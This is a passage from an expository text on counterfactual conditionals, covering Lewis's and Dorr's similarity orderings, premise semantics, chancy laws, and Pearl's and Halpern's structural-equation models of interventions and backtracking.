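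Lewis thought that keeping the laws would change the past too much. Small differences grow quickly, so he doubted that two deterministic worlds like ours could stay almost the same for long. Dorr replies that in our best deterministic theories, later states vary continuously with earlier ones. So if the past is finite, a world that starts close enough to ours will stay as close as we like until just before the blink.

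The growth of small differences also helps here. Worlds almost exactly like ours until that moment soon diverge into many futures, and we can expect her to blink in some of them. If she had blinked, the past would probably have differed only in microscopic ways that nobody would notice.

Some antecedents need larger changes. If a big comet had hit Washington yesterday, its path would probably have differed from its actual path for weeks or years. We might then conclude that astronomers would have seen it coming and the city would have been evacuated. Dorr suggests that we could still hold fixed the approximate history of the Earth, including what the astronomers saw, but this requires very unlikely events in the atmosphere or in the astronomers' brains.

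Dorr's main argument against miracles concerns Frank, who has devoted his career to defending a law that is in fact true. Frank is debating with Nancy, who wrongly thinks that the law has isolated exceptions. If the law is deterministic and any change to the present would have needed a miracle, this is true:

- If someone had brought Frank a glass of water, he would have spent his whole career defending a falsehood.

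This seems absurd. It would also give Frank an excuse for every blunder, because he could always say that if he had acted differently, his life's work would have been wrong. Marc Lange and Boris Kment hold that a law can remain a law in a world where a miracle makes it false. But that doesn't help Frank, because he cares whether the law is true.

Rejecting Past has no equally absurd consequence. A parallel case would need someone who devoted their career to a claim about the early universe that, together with the laws, rules out there being a glass of water on a particular lectern. Stated in the language of physics, this claim would have to describe a vast number of particles to an enormous number of decimal places. Nobody could believe it in that form, whereas the laws are probably simple enough for a person to defend.

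Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, finds both Past and Laws plausible and tries to keep them. If both are true on the same reading, Closure fails. This is a serious drawback, because Closure for two premises follows from Burgess's axioms, which hold on any ranking of worlds that meets his weak conditions. Dorr's position seems preferable, though it gives the same results as Lewis's for most everyday counterfactuals. On both views, recent history matches actual history for practical purposes until shortly before the antecedent comes true, and then events follow their usual course.

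### Which facts carry over?

Criterion 4 tells us to ignore approximate similarity after the divergence. An example that Pavel Tichý published in 1976 seems to support it. Jones always wears his hat when it rains. When it is dry, he wears it or leaves it at home at random. Today it is raining, so he is wearing his hat. Most people reject this sentence:

- If it had not been raining, Jones would have been wearing his hat.

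A dry world where Jones wears his hat has one more fact in common with ours than a dry world where he doesn't. If that fact counted toward nearness, the counterfactual "If it had been dry, Jones would have worn his hat" would be true. Criterion 4 gives the fact little or no weight, so the nearest dry worlds include both kinds, and the counterfactual is false.

But some later facts do seem to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example of David Sanford's, in which the hosts of a dinner are one artichoke short. It seems true that if they had bought another that morning, nobody would have gone without. We accept this because we hold fixed the number of people at dinner, even though dinner comes after the shopping. Similarly, when someone has declined to bet on a coin toss, we hold the result fixed in considering what would have happened if they had bet. Lewis knew that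 cases of this kind came out differently and wished he knew why.

The relevant difference seems to be dependence. Jones is wearing his hat because it is raining, so when we suppose that it is dry, we no longer have a reason to assume he is wearing it. The number of guests did not depend on the number of artichokes. Kment's ranking reflects this difference by making the importance of a shared fact depend on how we explain it.

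Lee Bowie objected that if we choose the criteria of similarity to fit the counterfactuals we already accept, the ranking can't explain why they are true. Paul Horwich wondered why people would have evolved such a complicated notion of similarity. Michael Morreau argued in 2010 that there is no sensible way to combine separate respects of similarity into an overall ranking. He adapted a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow, which shows that no method of combining individual preferences into a collective ranking can meet a few modest conditions at once.

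These objections are strongest against the claim that counterfactuals are true *because* of similarity, and weaker against the formal semantics, which needs only some ranking of worlds, whatever its source.

### Starting from facts instead of worlds

Premise semantics returns to Goodman's idea that we add the antecedent to a stock of facts. In the version of Kratzer (1981), the linguist Angelika Kratzer, we evaluate A □→ C as follows when there are finitely many facts:

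1. Take a set of facts, called premises, that are true at the world in question.
2. Add A.
3. Find every way of keeping as many premises as possible without contradicting A. A set of premises qualifies if we can't add another one without a contradiction.
4. A □→ C is true if C follows from A together with each of these sets.

Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. If we suppose that they were compatriots, and that everyone has just one nationality, we can keep either of these facts but not both. Keeping the first makes both men French, and keeping the second makes both Italian. Lewis treats these two outcomes as tied, so he concludes that if Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, both would have been French or both Italian, but not that both would have been French.

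The two approaches agree because, as Lewis proved in 1981, premise semantics is equivalent to a general form of ordering semantics that allows incomparable worlds. A set of premises gives an ordering in which u is at least as near as v if every premise true at v is also true at u. If there are finitely many worlds, an A-world is among the nearest exactly when no other A-world makes all the same premises true and at least one more. The premises true at such a world form one of the sets in step 3, and every set in step 3 arises in this way.

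We can also go from an ordering to premises. For each world v, take as a premise the set of worlds at least as near as v. The actual world belongs to every such set, so each premise is true. Applying the rule above to these premises gives back the original ordering. For example, if u is at least as near as v, then u belongs to every premise that contains v.

So we can't object to orderings on logical grounds while accepting premise sets. Swanson, in *On the Treatment of Incomparability in Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics*, also argues that both approaches handle incomparable worlds badly in certain cases, and reformulates them.

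The result depends on which premises we choose. Suppose we include every proposition that is true at the actual world w. Let A be false at w, and let u be any A-world, however strange. The proposition {w, u}, true only at w and u, is then a premise. It is consistent with A, and u is the only world where both are true. So every A-world comes from some set in step 3, and A □→ C is true only if A entails C. "If I had struck the match, it would have lit" would then be false, because striking a match does not entail that it lights.

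Kratzer's solution, in *Partition and revision* (1981), was to let the conversation determine how the facts are divided into premises. She left open how it does so, and thought this gave counterfactuals the right amount of vagueness.

Veltman's *Making Counterfactual Assumptions* (2005) gives a more definite rule, which gets Tichý's example right. The rule keeps only a smallest set of facts that settles all the others, given the known regularities. Because Jones always wears his hat in the rain, the fact that it is raining settles that he is wearing it, so the set does not include his wearing it as a separate fact. If it did, we could keep that fact when we supposed that it was dry. Instead, once we withdraw the fact that it is raining, we have no reason left to assume that he is wearing his hat.

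But one fact can settle another without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample by Katrin Schulz, in which a light is on only when two switches, A and B, are both up. A is up and B is down, so the light is off. It seems clear that if B had been up, the light would have been on.

One smallest set of facts that settles everything contains the positions of the two switches. Another contains the facts that A is up and the light is off, which together imply that B is down. To suppose that B is up, we could start from the second set and give up the fact that A is up. B would then be up, A down and the light still off, so Veltman's rule makes it false that the light would be on if B were up. We need to know that the light depends on the switches and not the reverse. Schulz represents this dependence with equations.

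### When the laws leave things to chance

So far, the laws have been deterministic. Quantum mechanics, on its standard interpretation, gives only probabilities, and this threatens even the dullest counterfactuals. Suppose I am holding a plate and say:

- If I had let go of this plate, it would have fallen to the floor.

According to physics, the plate would have had a minute chance of flying off sideways. A world where this happens contains no miracle, and it can match ours perfectly until I let go. It therefore ties with the ordinary worlds on criteria 1 to 3, and criterion 4 does not break the tie. Since the plate does not fall in every nearest world, the counterfactual is false. Alan Hájek, a philosopher of probability, accepts this kind of argument and concludes that most ordinary counterfactuals are false.

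Deterministic laws do not rule out bizarre outcomes. Dorr notes that some worlds that obey such laws and closely match ours until now contain sudden gusts of wind strong enough to carry a person away. A gust could presumably carry off a plate too. Dorr thinks we should usually ignore these worlds, but neither the laws nor a close match with our past excludes them.

Chance also revives the Nixon problem. In the cover-up world, a big miracle removes every trace of the button-press. If the laws are chancy, a long run of lucky accidents could instead remove the traces without breaking any law, and the resulting world would match ours almost everywhere.

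Lewis responded in 1986 by adding that "quasi-miracles" make a world less similar to ours. A quasi-miracle is an event that is both improbable and remarkable, such as a monkey at a typewriter producing a dissertation. Chance accidents that together erased every trace would also be remarkable, and perhaps so would a plate that flew sideways. This keeps the counterfactual about the plate true, but it also makes it true that the plate would not have flown sideways, even though there was a real chance that it would. It is also doubtful whether the truth about falling plates should depend on what we find remarkable.

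Leitgeb's *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A* allows A □→ C to be true even if C fails in some relevant worlds where A holds, as long as those exceptions are not too widespread. This fits the way we talk about dropped plates. But a simple rule that C must be highly probable given A would conflict with the conjunction axiom. If I had dropped a vast number of plates, each would very probably have hit the floor, but it might be quite improbable that all of them did. Leitgeb develops several more careful versions and describes the result as a variant of Lewis's semantics and logic.

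Another option is to give a counterfactual's consequent a probability instead of calling the counterfactual true or false. Banerjee, Laverick and Wiseman (2026) do this in *Counterfactual quantum measurements*, which develops their earlier adaptation of Lewis's criteria to quantum theory. Their antecedents are about measurement settings, as in "if Tara had measured something else", and they call the probability of the consequent its supposability.

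Lewis's criteria carry over as follows:

- Quantum theory allows an experimenter to choose any setting, so a change of setting requires neither a big miracle nor a small one. This covers criteria 1 and 3.
- For criterion 2, Banerjee and colleagues hold fixed every classical event, such as a setting or a measurement result, that the changed setting does not causally influence. They call these events fixtures, and include results that the person reasoning doesn't know.
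- As in criterion 4, approximate similarity plays no part.

Suppose Tara and Vlad each receive one of a pair of entangled particles and measure it along a direction of their choice, with the result "up" or "down". When they choose the same direction, their results are always opposite. When their directions are 60 degrees apart, their results are opposite three quarters of the time. In one run, the directions are 60 degrees apart and Tara gets "up". What would she have got if she had chosen Vlad's direction?

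Vlad's result is a fixture, because Tara's choice doesn't influence it. She doesn't know his result, but she can infer from her own that it was "down" with probability ¾. If he got "down", she would have got "up" had she measured in his direction. So the supposability of "up" is ¾. It would have been ½ if Vlad's result weren't held fixed.

Banerjee and colleagues apply the same method to an atom that emits light. They ask what a different kind of detector would have recorded, given that a photon detector clicked at a certain time.

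In this version, a diagram of causes and effects determines what stays fixed, so no one has to judge which worlds look alike. Lewis could not have used such a diagram in his definition, because he wanted to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals.

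## How do structural equations evaluate a counterfactual?

Schulz's two-switch light example showed that we need to know which facts depend on which. A causal model records these dependencies in equations. To evaluate a counterfactual, we replace the equation for the antecedent's variable and solve the equations again.

### Causal models

A causal model has exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, each with one equation that gives its value in terms of the other variables. A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable. The computer scientist Judea Pearl built a theory of counterfactuals on such models. In *Structural counterfactuals* (2013), he traces these models to work by econometricians in the 1940s and 1950s.

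Halpern uses the example of a forest fire with two possible causes. There are three inner variables, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no: L (lightning strikes), M (an arsonist drops a lit match) and F (the forest burns). One outer variable, E, covers whatever decides whether lightning strikes and whether the arsonist acts. We can give E four values, one for each combination, so that E = (1, 1) produces both lightning and a match. The equation for F depends on the wood:

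- **Dry wood:** F = max(L, M). F is the larger of the two values, so either cause is enough.
- **Wet wood:** F = min(L, M). F is the smaller of the two values, so a fire needs both causes.

These equations have a direction. Lightning and the match settle whether there is a fire, but the fire doesn't settle whether there was lightning.

A model is recursive if we can order its inner variables so that none depends on a later one, as with L, M, F. A recursive model has exactly one solution in each context, because we can work out the variables one at a time in that order. A model with feedback may have several solutions or none. For example, if X and Y can each be 0 or 1, the equations X = Y and Y = X have two solutions, while X = Y and Y = 1 − X have none.

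### Interventions

An intervention sets a variable to a value by replacing its equation and leaving all the other equations alone. Suppose that lightning struck and the arsonist dropped a match, so E = (1, 1), and someone says:

- If the arsonist had not dropped the match, there would have been no fire.

We replace the equation for M with M = 0 and solve again in the same context.

| | Dry wood | Wet wood |
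|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | F = max(1, 1) = 1 | F = min(1, 1) = 1 |
| After setting M to 0 | F = max(1, 0) = 1 | F = min(1, 0) = 0 |
| The counterfactual | false | true |

The same events happen in both forests, and only the equation for F differs. The actual events alone therefore don't settle the counterfactual.

Let Y_x(u) be the value of Y in context u after we set X to x. "If X had been x, Y would have been y" is true in u exactly when Y_x(u) = y.

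This answers Goodman's question about which facts to keep when we suppose the antecedent is true. We keep the context and every equation except the antecedent's. In Schulz's example, setting switch B to "up" does not affect switch A, which is already up, so the light is on. The method also gives the right result in the Nixon example. We replace only the equation for the button, so the wire still carries the signal and the missiles launch. Pearl rejects Fine's scenario, in which something stops the signal, because it changes more than is needed to press the button.

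Whether this method escapes Goodman's circle depends on what the equations are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pearl regards them as mechanisms or laws, whereas the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock regard each equation as a basic counterfactual. On Woodward and Hitchcock's view, the theory explains complicated counterfactuals in terms of simple ones but leaves the simple ones unexplained.

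An intervention is an operation on a model, so we also need to know which real actions correspond to it. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) gives the example of Sofia, who is sure that A causes B. She predicts that intervening on B will leave A unchanged. When Omar tries it and A changes, she replies that he must have intervened on A as well. If she counts an action as an intervention on B only when A stays the same, no experiment can prove her wrong.

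### Three steps

We often don't know the context, but we may be able to infer it from what happened. Pearl's procedure has three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the outer values from what we observed.
2. Intervene to make the antecedent true.
3. Compute the consequent from the changed equations and the inferred outer values.

Suppose a tomato plant's yield in kilos is Y = 2X + U, where X is the number of doses of fertiliser and U is the combined effect of everything else, such as soil and sunlight. A plant got one dose and yielded 3 kilos. How much would it have yielded with two doses?

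1. We have X = 1 and Y = 3, so U = 3 − 2 = 1.
2. Set X to 2.
3. Then Y = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 kilos.

If U averages 0 over the whole garden, plants that get two doses will yield 4 kilos on average, which is the best prediction for a plant we know nothing about. But this plant yielded a kilo more than average for its dose. We keep that extra kilo when we evaluate the counterfactual, so with two doses the plant would have yielded 5 kilos.

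Pearl's approach also separates the two Kennedy sentences. Let O be 1 if Oswald shot Kennedy, S be 1 if someone else did, and K = max(O, S) be 1 if Kennedy was killed. For the indicative "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", we treat the antecedent as evidence. Since K = 1, adding O = 0 forces S = 1, so the sentence is true. For the counterfactual, our evidence is that O = 1 and K = 1. This gives us no reason to believe in a second gunman, so S is probably 0. Setting O to 0 then makes K = 0, so Kennedy would probably have survived.

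Pearl describes his procedure as a concrete version of the Ramsey test, but he applies the test directly only to indicative conditionals. To evaluate a counterfactual, we change the model.

### When the context stays uncertain

Usually the evidence fits several contexts. We then need a probability P(u) for each context u. Let e be the evidence, and let P(u | e) be the probability of u given e. The probability of the counterfactual is

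P(Y_x = y | e) = Σ P(u | e), summing over the contexts u where Y_x(u) = y.

In words, we add up the probabilities of all the contexts in which Y would have been y.

*Sufficient Causes* (Pearl 2019) gives an example in which a fire needs both oxygen and a struck match. Two independent fair coins determine whether there is oxygen and whether someone strikes the match, so each of the four contexts has probability 1/4. Suppose we learn only that there is no fire. How likely is it that there would have been a fire if someone had struck the match?

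1. The absence of fire rules out the context with both oxygen and a struck match. The other three contexts now have probability 1/3 each.
2. Set the match variable to "struck".
3. There is now a fire only in the context with oxygen, so the answer is 1/3.

If we had no evidence, the answer would be 1/2, the probability of oxygen. Pearl also considers a version where the oxygen and the match always go together, as if one coin decided both. The probability of a fire, had someone struck the match, depends on the evidence:

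| What we know | Two coins | One coin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| There is no fire | 1/3 | 0 |
| There is no fire, and nobody struck the match | 1/2 | 0 |

The first row gives the predicted result of striking a match in a room we know nothing about, and this prediction is the same in both versions. But with one coin, a room without a fire has no oxygen, so striking a match there would have done nothing.

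Pearl's definition of the counterfactual probability includes the evidence that nobody struck the match, but his calculation omits it. If striking the match and the presence of oxygen are independent and each has probability 1/2, his calculation gives 1/3. With the full evidence, the answer is 1/2, because an unstruck match would not light with or without oxygen, so the absence of fire is no evidence about whether oxygen was present.

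### What experiments leave open

Even a perfect experiment may not settle a counterfactual. Suppose that half of all patients recover whether or not they take a certain drug. Let X be 1 for taking it, Y be 1 for recovering, and U be a fair coin. At least two models fit:

- **Useless drug:** Y = U. Each patient's fate is the same with or without the drug.
- **Mixed drug:** Y = 1 if X = U, and Y = 0 otherwise. Half the patients recover only if they take the drug, and the other half only if they don't.

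Anna took the drug and recovered, so U = 1 for her in both models. If the drug is useless, she would have recovered without it, but if its effect is mixed, she would have stayed ill. No trial can distinguish the two models, because we can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

The mixed-drug equation also describes Pearl's example of a game in which players win by guessing a coin toss. Each guess wins half the time, but any winner knows that the other guess would have lost. We know this because the rules of the game determine the equation. For a drug, we rarely know the equation, and the data then often give only upper and lower limits on the probability of the counterfactual.

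The statistician Philip Dawid has a deeper objection, which is that there may be nothing real for U to describe. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, agrees that Pearl can't always assume a hidden variable that removes all chance, even in a deterministic world. Here is a small version of his argument:

1. Let V be a variable with three values, 1, 2 and 3, and suppose that no real differences exist within any of them. Let Y = V.
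2. Let Z record only whether V is 1. When V is not 1, Z leaves it to chance whether Y is 2 or 3.
3. To remove the chance, we add a variable W that distinguishes V = 2 from V = 3.
4. In Pearl's framework, every combination of values must be possible, so W must be able to take either value when V is 1.
5. But then V = 1 covers two different situations, which contradicts the first assumption.

One could reply that we should have used V instead of Z, but Beckers answers that we have no general test for choosing the right variables.

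Dawid concludes that counterfactuals are meaningless when no real hidden variable exists, but Beckers assigns them probabilities. If a model includes every real cause and some chance remains, he treats the outcomes under different interventions as independent. If only the drug and chance affect recovery, Anna's recovery with the drug is no evidence about whether she would have recovered without it, so the probability that she would have is 1/2. In the useless-drug and mixed-drug models, that probability is 1 and 0, respectively.

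This proposal changes which assumptions are reasonable. Statisticians using deterministic models often narrow down the answer by assuming that the drug never prevents a recovery. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) points out that such assumptions fit chancy models badly because they require probabilities of 0 or 1. If the outcomes with and without the drug are independent, the chance that the drug prevents a recovery is the chance of recovering without it times the chance of not recovering with it. This product is 0 only if nobody recovers without the drug or everybody recovers with it.

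### Why interventions never backtrack

An intervention in a recursive model can change only the variable we set and the variables that depend on it, directly or through others. Every other variable keeps the same equation and inputs, so its value can't change.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The position of the gas knob determines the flame, which determines how well the meat cooks. The flame was high and the meat was well done. If the flame had been low, the meat would have been rare. But it is false that if the meat had been rare, the flame would have been low. Setting the meat to "rare" removes the equation that connects it to the flame, so the flame stays high.

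In the first of Pearl's three steps, we reason from effects to causes, as when we inferred U from the tomato plant's yield, but we use only what actually happened, not the counterfactual's antecedent.

Pearl's method sometimes gives the wrong answer because it doesn't backtrack from effects to their causes. In an example by Eric Hiddleston, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lighting a cannon causes a flash and a bang at the same time. Nobody lit the cannon, so there was neither. It seems true that if there had been a flash, there would have been a bang. But Pearl's method produces the flash by an intervention that leaves the cannon unlit, so there is no bang and the counterfactual is false.

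### Keeping the equations and changing the context

In the cannon example, we naturally suppose that someone lit the cannon. This changes the context and leaves the equations alone. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, develop this alternative, which corresponds to Dorr's view that the laws would have been the same and the past slightly different. Their example has three equations:

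- X = U₁
- Y = X + U₂
- Z = X + Y + U₃

We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so U₁ = 1, U₂ = 1 and U₃ = −1. What would X and Z have been if Y had been 3? If we intervene on Y, then X stays at 1 and Z becomes 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. If we keep all the equations, U₁ and U₂ have to add up to 3, and there are infinitely many ways to do this. Here are three:

| What changes | U₁ | U₂ | X | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
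| Only U₂ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Only U₁ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Both equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

To choose among them, von Kügelgen and colleagues assign each alternative context a probability given the actual one, normally higher for closer contexts. In one version, the probabilities follow bell curves centred on the actual values. The most likely value of X is then 1 + r/(1 + r), where r is the variance of the curve for U₁ divided by that of the curve for U₂. If U₁ and U₂ can change equally easily, r = 1 and X is most likely 1.5. If U₁ hardly ever changes, r is close to 0 and the answer is close to the one we get by intervening.

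This method gives no answer to a backtracking counterfactual if no context makes its antecedent true. It also can't distinguish causes from effects. The equations X = U and Y = X have the same solutions in every context as Y = U and X = Y, so the two models give the same answer to every backtracking counterfactual, although X causes Y in the first and Y causes X in the second. Interventions distinguish the models, since setting X changes Y only in the first.

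Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore don't present backtracking as a replacement for interventions. They cite experiments in which people were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of a counterfactual event, while most did not when asked about its effects. It seems right to use backtracking for the first kind of question and interventions for the second, because "What would have led to a flash?" is a question about the context, and questions about a flash's effects usually are not.

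We still have to decide which parts of the context may change. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) treats this as a separate choice, made before assigning probabilities to the changes. If only U₂ may change in the example, Z would have been 3, the same value as when we intervene on Y. If only U₁ may change, Z would have been 4.

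## Are interventions a special case of nearest worlds?

After an intervention in a recursive model, the equations have exactly one solution. We can think of that solution as a world where the antecedent is true, so interventions work rather like Stalnaker's selection function, which also returns one world for each antecedent. But a selection function has to agree with a ranking of worlds, and replacing equations doesn't involve one.

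Pearl thinks his theory doesn't need a similarity ranking. On his view, counterfactuals rest on the mechanisms that the equations describe, and if we want a notion of similarity, we can read it into interventions "as an afterthought". He adds that people agree about counterfactuals so readily that they must share something like a similarity ranking and store it compactly. Equations are compact. For example, a causal model of twenty yes-or-no variables needs only twenty equations, while a ranking has to order over a million combinations of values.

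The causal framework doesn't need a ranking of worlds, but it may still agree with a theory that uses one. In 1998, David Galles and Pearl compared the axioms of the two frameworks and argued that for recursive models, the causal framework "does not add any restrictions to counterfactuals beyond those imposed by Lewis's framework".

### Three axioms for interventions

As before, Y_x(u) is the value of Y in context u after we set X to x, and Y_xw(u) is its value after we also set W to w. X can stand for several variables or for none.

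| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Setting a variable to the value it would have anyway changes nothing else. | If W_x(u) = w, then Y_xw(u) = Y_x(u) |
| Effectiveness | A variable has the value we set it to. | X_xw(u) = x |
| Reversibility | If setting W to w makes Y equal y, and setting Y to y makes W equal w, then Y equals y anyway. | If Y_xw(u) = y and W_xy(u) = w, then Y_x(u) = y |

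Composition and effectiveness also hold for nearest worlds. Effectiveness follows from reflexivity ("if A were true, A would be true"). Composition is a case of cautious monotonicity, which lets us add to a supposition anything that would be true under it without losing its other consequences.

Reversibility is less familiar, but the gas grill illustrates it. A high flame makes the meat well done. If the flame is also high when we set the meat to "well done", then it is high without that intervention, because setting the meat has no effect on the flame. The meat is therefore well done without the intervention too. The same reasoning works for any two variables in a recursive model, because at least one of them has no effect on the other. Halpern points out that W and Y must be different variables. If they were the same, effectiveness would make both conditions true, and the axiom would wrongly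 imply that Y already has any value we could set it to.

Reversibility also holds in models with feedback, provided that every intervention has exactly one solution:

1. Take the solution after setting X and W, in which Y = y, and the solution after setting X and Y, in which W = w.
2. Both are solutions after setting X, W and Y together, so they are the same state.
3. That state obeys Y's equation, because we did not replace it in the first case, and W's equation, because we did not replace it in the second.
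4. It is therefore the solution after setting X alone, and Y = y in it.

The axiom can fail when there is more than one solution. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) describes the axiom's role as ruling out the multiple solutions that feedback loops can produce.

Halpern proved that composition, effectiveness and reversibility are part of a complete system for models where every intervention has exactly one solution. The rest of the system is the laws of elementary logic and two axioms saying that each variable has exactly one value after an intervention. Recursive models need one more axiom, which rules out feedback.

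### An ordering that breaks reversibility

Halpern's counterexample to reversibility for nearest worlds has three yes-or-no variables and eight worlds, one for each combination of values. The actual world is (0,0,0). The nearest other world is (1,0,0), then (1,1,1), and the other five are further away.

To give the numbers a meaning, let X1 be 1 if the band plays, X2 be 1 if Ann dances and X3 be 1 if Bob dances. Ann and Bob are shy, and neither would dance without the other. The ordering makes all of these true:

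- If the band had played and Ann had danced, Bob would have danced.
- If the band had played and Bob had danced, Ann would have danced.
- If the band had played, neither would have danced.

The nearest world where the band plays and Ann dances is (1,1,1), where Bob dances too. This is also the nearest world where the band plays and Bob dances. Reversibility therefore implies that Bob would have danced if the band had played. But the nearest world where the band plays is (1,0,0), where neither dances, so reversibility fails in this example.

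The three sentences make sense together. Suppose we write equations on which each person dances exactly when the band plays and the other person dances. Setting X1 to 1, so that the band plays, leaves two solutions, one where both dance and one where neither does. Lewis's framework lets us rank the world where neither dances as nearer, a preference the equations can't express.

So recursive models add a restriction, reversibility, and Galles and Pearl's claim is false as worded. Galles and Pearl themselves had shown that reversibility holds in recursive models but not in Lewis's framework. If their comparison of axioms worked, it would support the converse claim that nearest worlds add no restrictions to those of causal models. Pearl told Halpern in 2010 that he had meant "recursive" to apply to both kinds of model. Halpern then defined a recursive ordering of worlds, which nobody had done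 before.

### From equations to an ordering

Halpern builds an ordering of worlds from a recursive model. The worlds are all the combinations of values for the outer and inner variables, and only those with the same context (the same values for the outer variables) are accessible from the actual world. For each intervention, the model's solution under that intervention must be nearer to the actual world than any other world where the antecedent holds. Halpern leaves the rest of the ordering open.

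One rule that meets this requirement is to list the variables so that none depends on a later one, then compare two worlds at the first variable whose equation holds in one world but not the other. The world where it holds is nearer. Here is the result for the forest fire when there was both lightning and a match. Each triple gives the values of L (lightning), M (match) and F (fire).

| Place | Equations broken | Dry wood | Wet wood |
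|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | (1,1,1) | (1,1,1) |
| 2 | F | (1,1,0) | (1,1,0) |
| 3 | M | (1,0,1) | (1,0,0) |
| 4 | M and F | (1,0,0) | (1,0,1) |
| 5 | L | (0,1,1) | (0,1,0) |
| 6 | L and F | (0,1,0) | (0,1,1) |
| 7 | L and M | (0,0,0) | (0,0,0) |
| 8 | all three | (0,0,1) | (0,0,1) |

The nearest world without a match is (1,0,1) if the wood is dry and (1,0,0) if it is wet, which is also what we get by setting M to 0 in the equations.

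The rule always works because the solution after an intervention is nearer than any other world where the antecedent holds. The first variable on which the two worlds differ can't be one that we set, since both give those the same values. The solution satisfies this variable's equation. The other world has a different value for the variable but the same values for everything before it, so it breaks the equation. The two worlds break the same equations up to that point, so the solution is nearer.

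A broken equation resembles one of Lewis's small miracles. A world departs from the actual one at the first equation it breaks, so under the rule, worlds that match our history for longer are nearer. Among worlds that depart at the same point, those without a further miracle are nearer, so the missiles launch in the nearest world where Nixon presses the button.

### From an ordering to equations

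Halpern calls an ordering recursive if it has no ties, has a world for every combination of values, and lets us list the variables so that setting a later one never changes an earlier one, whatever other variables we have set. The shy couple's ordering is not recursive because, once the band is playing, setting Ann to "dances" changes Bob and setting Bob to "dances" changes Ann, so neither can come first in the list.

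Given a recursive ordering around a world w, we can build the equations one at a time:

1. The first variable on the list always takes the value it has at w.
2. For each later variable, take every combination of values for the variables before it. Find the nearest world with that combination and read off the later variable's value there.

In the dry-wood column, the nearest world with lightning and no match is (1,0,1), the nearest with a match and no lightning is (0,1,1), and the nearest with neither is (0,0,0). In these worlds and the actual world, (1,1,1), there is a fire exactly when there is lightning or a match, which is the equation F = max(L, M) we started from.

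Halpern proved that both translations preserve truth, so exactly the same sentences are valid for recursive causal models and for recursive orderings. Interventions in recursive models are therefore the special case of nearest worlds in which the orderings are recursive.

The equivalence covers only sentences that an intervention can evaluate. Their antecedents set one or more variables to particular values, and no counterfactual occurs inside another. Halpern's example of an excluded sentence is that a candidate would have won if he had picked a different running mate or spent his campaign money more wisely.

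### Three lamps in a ring

Halpern reached this result by translating models because he found a flaw in Galles and Pearl's comparison of axioms. Their argument doesn't use the assumption that a model has no feedback, so if it were sound, it would also apply to any model where every intervention has exactly one solution. But Halpern constructed such a model that no ordering of worlds can match.

Think of it as three lamps in a ring. Each lamp is on exactly when the lamp before it is on and the lamp after it is off:

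- X1 = not-X2 and X3
- X2 = X1 and not-X3
- X3 = not-X1 and X2

With no intervention, all the lamps are off. If lamp 1 were on, lamp 2 would have to be off and lamp 3 on, but lamp 3 can't be on unless lamp 2 is. So lamp 1 is off, which keeps lamp 2 off, which keeps lamp 3 off. Setting any one lamp to "off" has the same result, because each lamp needs the one before it. If we set two lamps, the third lamp's equation fixes its value. Setting a single lamp to "on" also has exactly one solution:

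| Intervention | Lamp 1 | Lamp 2 | Lamp 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set lamp 1 to "on" | on | on | off |
| Set lamp 2 to "on" | off | on | on |
| Set lamp 3 to "on" | on | off | on |

Suppose that some ordering of worlds agreed with this table. Take a nearest world v where at least one lamp is on, and suppose that lamp 1 is on there. Any world where lamp 1 is on has at least one lamp on, so none is nearer than v. So v is a nearest world where lamp 1 is on, and by the table lamp 2 is on at v and lamp 3 is off. By the same reasoning, v is also a nearest world where lamp 2 is on, so by the table lamp 3 is on at v, which is a contradiction. The table has the same pattern for each lamp, so starting with lamp 2 or lamp 3 leads to a similar contradiction.

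The proof doesn't assume that there is only one nearest world or that all worlds are comparable, so it applies to Lewis's theory as well as Stalnaker's. Causal models with unique solutions are therefore not a special case of orderings of worlds, nor are orderings a special case of these models. The lamps satisfy three counterfactuals that no ordering can make true together, and an ordering can violate reversibility, which these models never do.

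### The missing axiom

Galles and Pearl showed that all but one of the Lewis axioms they listed follow from their own. The remaining axiom has antecedents containing "or", and they set it aside as irrelevant, since interventions never have such antecedents.

But a proof can use sentences containing "or" even if its conclusion contains none. The proof that the lamps' table is impossible uses the "or" axiom to establish the general step that if A □→ B and B □→ C, then (A or B) □→ C. By this axiom, what would be so on each of two suppositions would be so if at least one of them held.

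1. A □→ B is given and B □→ B is trivial, so the "or" axiom gives (A or B) □→ B.
2. "(A or B) and B" is equivalent to B, so B □→ C gives ((A or B) and B) □→ C.
3. The weak form of transitivity, which also depends on the "or" axiom, lets us chain these two results to get (A or B) □→ C.

We can apply this step to the lamps. If lamp 1 were on, lamp 2 would be on, and if lamp 2 were on, lamp 3 would be on. So if lamp 1 or lamp 2 were on, lamp 3 would be on. If lamp 3 were on, lamp 2 would be off. Using the step again, if any lamp were on, lamp 2 would be off. By the same reasoning, lamps 1 and 3 would be off too. So if at least one lamp were on, all three would be off, which is impossible when worlds with a lamp on are accessible.

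Halpern showed that any proof that the lamps' table is impossible must use the "or" axiom, because the other axioms, restricted to antecedents that interventions can handle, are true of the lamps.

### Which causal models fit an ordering?

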